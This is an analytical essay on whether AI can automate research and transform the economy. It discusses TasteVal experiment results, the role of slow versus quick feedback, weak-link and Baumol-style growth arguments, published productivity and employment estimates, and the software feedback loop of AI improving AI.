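Diminishing returns can explain why the two measures differ. Suppose an expert scores 0.97 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that scores 1.00 after 20 hours has a compute multiplier of 2, although it is only 3% ahead of the expert at that point. Once most attempts have levelled off, a small improvement in score can appear as a large compute multiplier.

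Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model compare 540 of the models' chosen solutions with the published literature. Many combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none contained a new component. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best attempts found no inventions either.

The experts did not invent anything in these tasks either. 20% of their solutions followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may reward it too rarely. TasteVal therefore supports the view that quick search finds mostly modest improvements, but it doesn't show that people would do better under the same conditions.

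Models were clearly worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. People usually tested one change at a time, but the model tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom gave up on an idea halfway.

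Good taste also includes knowing which experiments are unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the score would not change and the best accuracy that random variation in the scores allows. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Developers can train this skill without waiting for new experiments, because a laboratory's records already contain the results of past ones.

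When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as in tasks that run on one chip and have a reliable score. Frontier experiments are larger and run in parallel. TasteVal also gives models the problem to solve, so it can't show whether they are getting better at choosing problems.

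### When the score is hidden

Frontier researchers often have to decide for themselves how to measure progress. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which they withheld both the score and the method for calculating it. On these versions, the compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts did not attempt these versions, and their scores might have dropped just as much. The models' behavior is perhaps more informative. Both built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which was often a poor guide. Building a good proxy for an unseen goal is a large part of real research, and models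 seem to be getting better at it.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes a related distinction between software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and all other tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt forecast that by the end of that year, models would succeed half the time at the easily checked tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks need few new ideas. Greenblatt expected models to succeed 90% of the time only at far shorter tasks, more like those that take people hours or days.

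Models can complete tasks of these lengths because they can write a small part of a program, test it, repair it and go on to the next. One participant in the replies to the essay suggested that even dividing such work into fairly modest steps might not slow it down much. A longer task then has more steps but not slower feedback, much as in a proof that a computer checks line by line.

Some AI research tasks have fast, cheap feedback, and others don't. It is easy and cheap to check whether a change makes a training program run faster without altering its output. Checking whether a new optimizer helps a frontier-sized model is also easy, since the loss gives the answer, but it is very expensive. Deciding whether a new safety evaluation measures the right thing is hard no matter how much a laboratory spends. Laboratories should therefore be able to automate the tasks with fast, cheap feedback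 long before the rest.

### Is long feedback what the models lack?

Some of the models' worst failures are on tasks with quick results, so a lack of training on slow outcomes is probably not the main reason they fail. Engineers can usually test inference code for speed and correctness within hours, but OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of tasks of this kind. A shortage of examples is a more likely cause, because companies keep such specialised code private, as Cotra's critic pointed out in 2022.

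Simple instructions also fix some of the failures. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents written guidance on finding ideas and managing experiments, along with regular checklists, Claude Opus's average gain rose from 10.4% to 20.1% and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. The models already had the necessary skills but did not use them without a reminder. Training on whole projects might have taught them the same habits, but it evidently isn't the only remedy.

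More thinking may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran, it predicted results more often and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the 95% range of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement.

The larger failures are harder to explain. An agent that cannot invent a method as good as SDPO may lack practice at whole research projects, may have seen too few similar inventions, or may not be capable enough yet. The rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues fit all three explanations.

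Developers could test whether short feedback is enough by training one copy of a model on the outcomes of complete research attempts and another on short tasks, using the same amount of compute for each, then comparing the two on new problems. At TasteVal's cost of $282 an attempt, 100,000 practice attempts would cost about $28 million. The experiments in those attempts would use about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP a second and excluding the compute for the agents' own thinking. That is about 6% of the limit that Kaplan gives for most of 2026's Claude models. Each attempt would last at most five days, and thousands could run at once.

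Even the long version of the feedback loop is short enough to train directly on designing and interpreting experiments. Feedback on choosing problems takes longer. Records of past AI research have the same kinds of gaps as records of old drug trials, so developers who wanted to score a model's choices about today's open questions would have to wait until the field learned which ones mattered.

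## Would automating only short tasks transform the economy?

Suppose AI could do every task that gives quick feedback, but none whose outcome takes months or years to appear. This would be valuable. Whether it would make the economy grow ten times as fast depends on how much the remaining tasks hold back everything else, and on whether an AI that is good at quick tasks could help build one that handles the slow tasks.

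### How much work has quick feedback?

In 2020 Cotra guessed that models trained with short horizons could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do. The guess assumed training methods much like those of the time. The main example was a customer service agent, which developers could build in four steps:

1. Train a language model on a large amount of text from the internet, until it writes sensible English.
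2. Train it further to predict what human representatives said in transcripts of recorded calls.
3. Connect it to live calls, turning the customer's speech into text and the model's replies into speech, with a person ready to step in.
4. Have supervisors or customers rate its calls, train a second model to predict the ratings, and use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted rating.

The rating arrives soon after each call, but it is a proxy. The company mainly wants to keep the customer, and it may not learn whether it has until the contract comes up for renewal.

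Cotra's other examples included booking appointments, copy-editing, looking up research papers, and factory work such as tying knots or folding. These all divide into short, fairly repetitive pieces, and developers can collect examples of them or build exercises for a model to practise on. Cotra claimed that a large enough model could learn such work, but did not claim that training one would be profitable.

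The 5% was a cautious lower bound, and AI can now do some work that was not on the list, such as software projects that take a person a week. If AI took over exactly 5% of all labour and the workers moved to equally productive jobs, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 5%. An economy that doubles every two and a half years, as transformative AI would require, grows by that much in about two months.

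Employment would probably fall by much less than 5%, because new technology also creates work. Cotra points out that machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, with little or no lasting effect on the share of people who can find a job.

### When the remaining tasks limit the gain

Suppose that 80% of all labour goes into quick tasks and 20% into slow ones, and that the economy needs the two in fixed proportions. For example, every new product takes 80 hours of design and programming and 20 hours of deciding what to build. If AI does the 80 hours for free, and the people who used to do that work can decide what to build as well as those already doing so, five times as many people are available for the slow tasks. Output rises fivefold and then stops growing, because everyone is already working on the slow tasks, which AI cannot do.

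The gain is much smaller if few people can change jobs. If a share *m* of the displaced workers can do the slow tasks, output becomes

(0.2 + 0.8*m*) / 0.2 = 1 + 4*m*

times its old level. With *m* at a quarter, output only doubles. If none of them can do the slow tasks, output does not rise at all, and 80% of workers have lost their jobs to a technology that produces nothing extra.

Even the full fivefold gain would be a one-time increase. At the growth rate that transformative AI implies, output rises fivefold in less than six years. AI confined to quick tasks could therefore produce transformative growth for a few years at most, and only if companies and workers adapted extraordinarily fast.

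Fixed proportions are a pessimistic assumption, because people can often use more of what has become cheap. A company that can design products for almost nothing might launch twenty and keep the ones that sell, instead of spending a year choosing one. The elasticity of substitution between quick and slow tasks measures how easily quick tasks can replace slow ones. The table assumes that AI makes quick tasks unlimited and free, and that they made up 80% of costs before.

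| Elasticity | Output if no workers move | Output if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 5× |
| 0.2 | 1.5× | 7.5× |
| 0.5 | 5× | 25× |
| 0.8 | 625× | 3,125× |

The fivefold limit therefore depends on the assumption of fixed proportions. If the elasticity of substitution between quick and slow tasks is 0.5, the gain is large enough to keep a transformed economy growing for more than a decade. At 0.8, the limit is so high that it hardly matters. Nobody has measured this elasticity, and it probably varies a lot between industries. A software company can replace some planning with trial and error, for example, but a hospital can't choose an operation by trying many of them on a patient.

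### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones made a more general version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), which treats AI as the latest stage of automation. They found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but that a few tasks that resist automation could prevent it. In slides from a 2025 talk at the Hoover Institution, Jones connects this to Baumol's cost disease. When machines make most things cheaper, work that machines can't speed up becomes relatively expensive, and people spend a growing share of their money on it. For example, a string quartet still takes four musicians half an hour to play, as it did two centuries ago, but their time costs far more.

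In later work, Jones calls such tasks weak links. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers calculate extremely fast, but people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. On this argument, growth will speed up a great deal only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. The argument does not rely on doubts about AI's abilities, which Jones expects to keep growing very rapidly (Conversable Economist, *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

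Economic history provides some support. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much of the growth in US total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, depended on machines taking over new tasks. It finds that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but the machines they already used had improved as fast as they really did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

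By analogy, AI that keeps getting better at quick tasks but never learns to do slow ones would soon add little to growth. Improving customer service from very good to superhuman, for example, is worth much less than automating a second kind of work. The 87% is uncertain, however, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

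The tasks that remain also need not be those with slow feedback. Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do entirely from home account for 46% of American wages. If AI did all of that work, including the strategy and the long research projects, and the economy needed every kind of work in fixed proportions, output would rise by a factor of at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9. Plumbing and nursing would then be the bottleneck, although a plumber usually finds out within minutes whether a repair has worked. A task might resist automation because its feedback loop is long, or because capable robots are hard to build.

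### Acemoglu's easy and hard tasks

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu distinguishes easy-to-learn tasks from hard-to-learn ones, which comes close to the distinction between short and long feedback. In an easy-to-learn task, such as boiling an egg, an action is clearly linked to a measurable outcome. In a hard-to-learn task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough and choosing a treatment, the right action depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. AI would have to learn hard tasks largely by imitating people, so he expects it to do little better than they do.

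The two distinctions differ when a task has slow feedback but a clear outcome, such as whether a patient is alive after five years. Such a task could still be easy to learn by Acemoglu's definition if developers had enough past cases.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would take over or assist with about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and that it would cut their total cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the whole decade. The experiments behind the savings estimate mostly covered easy tasks, so he assumed smaller savings on hard ones, which lowered the productivity gain to about 0.53%.

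This was an early forecast, and AI has since become far more capable than it was in the experiments he used. The 4.6% in particular looks much too low for the models of 2026, although it also depends on how many companies find it profitable to use them. The calculation is more useful for showing that large savings on a small share of tasks add up to little.

Other forecasts vary widely. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at a much larger effect. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, interviewed for the Chinese news outlet Yicai (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*), predicted a healthy rise in productivity growth but no explosion. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the most optimistic forecast in the table.

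| Forecast | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth for a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Adds 0.7 percentage points a year over the same period |
| Furman, in Feng | Raises labour productivity growth from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, if AI continues the historical pattern | Economic growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 |
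| Jones and Tonetti, if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry | Growth explodes, with incomes becoming infinite in the model around 2060 |
| Bayesian Investor | Economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

Only the last two come near transformative growth, about 32% a year. Bayesian Investor reports a 2040 growth rate of 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, and expects more because automation could happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces much of the wider disagreement to weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes only once AI has automated the last weak link. People who expect AI to do everything within ten years can therefore accept the weak-link argument and still predict explosive growth. They disagree with Jones about how long the last tasks will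 take to automate, and slow feedback is one of the main reasons to think that some could take a long time.

### What has happened to output so far?

AI has already raised America's GDP a little, but mainly through investment and rising share prices rather than by making work more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the boom in data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres had grown by 1.3% of GDP more than its earlier trend implied, but most of the extra spending went on imported equipment, which does not count towards American output. The data-centre boom and the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

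Construction and share prices would have had these effects even if AI did no useful work, so they provide almost no evidence about which tasks it can do. Productivity is better evidence. Furman thinks that AI has begun to raise it slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large." In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the newest models came out.

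A small effect is consistent with slow tasks holding back the gains, but low adoption is a simpler explanation. Carollo and colleagues report that most companies use AI very little or not at all. Furman told Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms have learned how to get large gains from it, while some others are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it. Until many more companies use AI heavily, economists can't tell from national statistics how much the remaining tasks limit AI's value.

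### What has happened to jobs?

The effects on employment may be easier to see. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study the labour market. America has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, some 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies hiring less rather than from layoffs.

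Finance, information and business services are producing more with fewer people, but AI is only one of several possible reasons. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) warns that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap between output and employment. The timing supports this, because the report dates the first job losses in these industries to late 2022, when AI could do very little office work.

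Payroll records give stronger evidence that AI is involved. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data up to September 2025 from ADP, America's largest payroll software provider. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole company, such as higher borrowing costs. The result also holds when technology firms, which did much of the excessive hiring, are excluded. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace people's work rather than assist with it.

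This is roughly what one would expect if AI were taking over quick tasks first. Junior staff do much of the work that somebody can check the same day, such as drafting a document or fixing a bug, while senior staff are more likely to decide what the company should do. But companies also tend to cut back on new recruits first in any slowdown, and experienced workers may have kept their jobs for reasons unrelated to how hard their work is to automate.

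If the pattern continues, slow tasks could become a tighter bottleneck. People learn to do long projects partly by practising the short tasks within them, and young workers could lose this experience, according to the report described by Irwin and Brown. In the example with fixed proportions, this would reduce *m*, the share of displaced workers who can do the remaining work. Companies save money immediately when they stop hiring juniors, but might not notice a shortage of experienced managers for ten or twenty years.

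### The software feedback loop

AI that was good only at quick tasks might still transform the economy indirectly. It could automate much of AI research and so produce better AI, which would do better research, until some later system could also handle slow tasks such as running companies or choosing drug targets. This would work only if AI research needs little slow feedback, which is doubtful for choosing research problems.

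Eth and Davidson ask whether this loop could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, once AI can do all the research. They use "software" to mean everything that improves AI without more or better chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. Better software is equivalent to having more and better researchers, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last.

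The balance depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. If software doubled every year while total effort doubled every 18 months, for example, *r* would be 1.5. Call the level of software *S* and the total effort *R*. Then

*S* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

and, if AI does all the research, new effort is added at a rate proportional to *S*. The growth rate of software is then proportional to

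*S*<sup>1 − 1/*r*</sup>.

Progress accelerates when *r* > 1, because the exponent is then positive and software grows faster as it improves. When *r* is below 1, discoveries become harder more quickly than the AI researchers improve, so progress slows.

The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes three months. Even after six years of rapid algorithmic progress, it would take about a 20-million-fold gain to bring Cotra's long-horizon estimate down to the compute of most of 2026's Claude models.

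| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for a 1,000-fold gain | Time for a 20-million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 13 years | Almost 1,000 years |
| 1.0 | The same time | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 19 months | 26 months |
| 2.0 | 29% less | 10 months | 10 months |

Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above 1, because software seems to have improved faster than research effort has grown. For example, OpenAI found that the computation needed to run an image-recognition system of a given quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field.

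A serious weakness of this evidence is that researchers also had more and more computing power over those years, so some of the progress attributed to them may have come from larger experiments. In a simple model where thinking has a weight of *a* in research and compute has a weight of 1 − *a*, the condition *r* > 1 becomes *a* × *r* > 1 with fixed chips. If *a* is 0.35, the highest weight for labour in METR's forecasting model, *r* has to be above about 2.9. The condition returns to *r* > 1 if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs in the same proportion, an assumption that Eth and Davidson partly rely on.

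They also discuss how long each new system takes to train. With *r* at 2, the tenth doubling in the table would take only about four days, which is impossible if a new model needs months of training. They suggest that more efficient methods could shorten training too, but a laboratory that used its gains to train faster could not also use all of them to train larger models, so the last row of the table is better read as a limit than a forecast.

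Even if the loop works, the resulting AI still has to learn the slow tasks. It might need far fewer examples than today's models, or developers might afford training runs with long horizons. Neither would remove the delays in clinical trials. Very capable AI would probably reach the remaining weak links much sooner than Jones expects, but some would still take years to remove.

### The case for broad automation

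Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize to help automate work, expect the main feedback loop to run through the whole economy. They think AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work in many industries, and that companies will reinvest the extra output in chips, power stations and data, improving AI so that it can do more work. They point out that much of past growth came from accumulating machines and buildings rather than from research.

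They give several reasons to doubt that AI research will advance much faster than everything else. A researcher's job is as messy as most other office jobs, so a system that could do all of it could probably do many of those too. Research also needs compute and real-world data, and some of the most important methods work only at large scale. In 2025 Erdil gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade while the stock of compute no more than doubled. His median estimate for automating all remote work was about twenty years.

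AI has improved very quickly at coding and mathematics since Erdil made these estimates, so twenty years now looks long for much of the remote work whose results a machine can check. But AI agents still fail at many ordinary tasks inside research companies, which fits Erdil's point that the whole job is much harder to automate than the coding part.

The two sides disagree more about the order of events than about the outcome. Erdil and Besiroglu also think that AI could cause explosive growth once it has automated most work. They disagree with Eth and Davidson about whether AI researchers can keep improving AI rapidly by thinking harder while the supply of chips and of data from the wider economy grows slowly.

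If they can, slow feedback in management or medicine would do little to delay very capable AI, though it could still delay the economic benefits. If they can't, developers will need the money and experience from using AI in thousands of different jobs. Training a model to manage factories would mean waiting to see whether the factories succeed or fail, and such delays would partly determine how fast AI itself improves.
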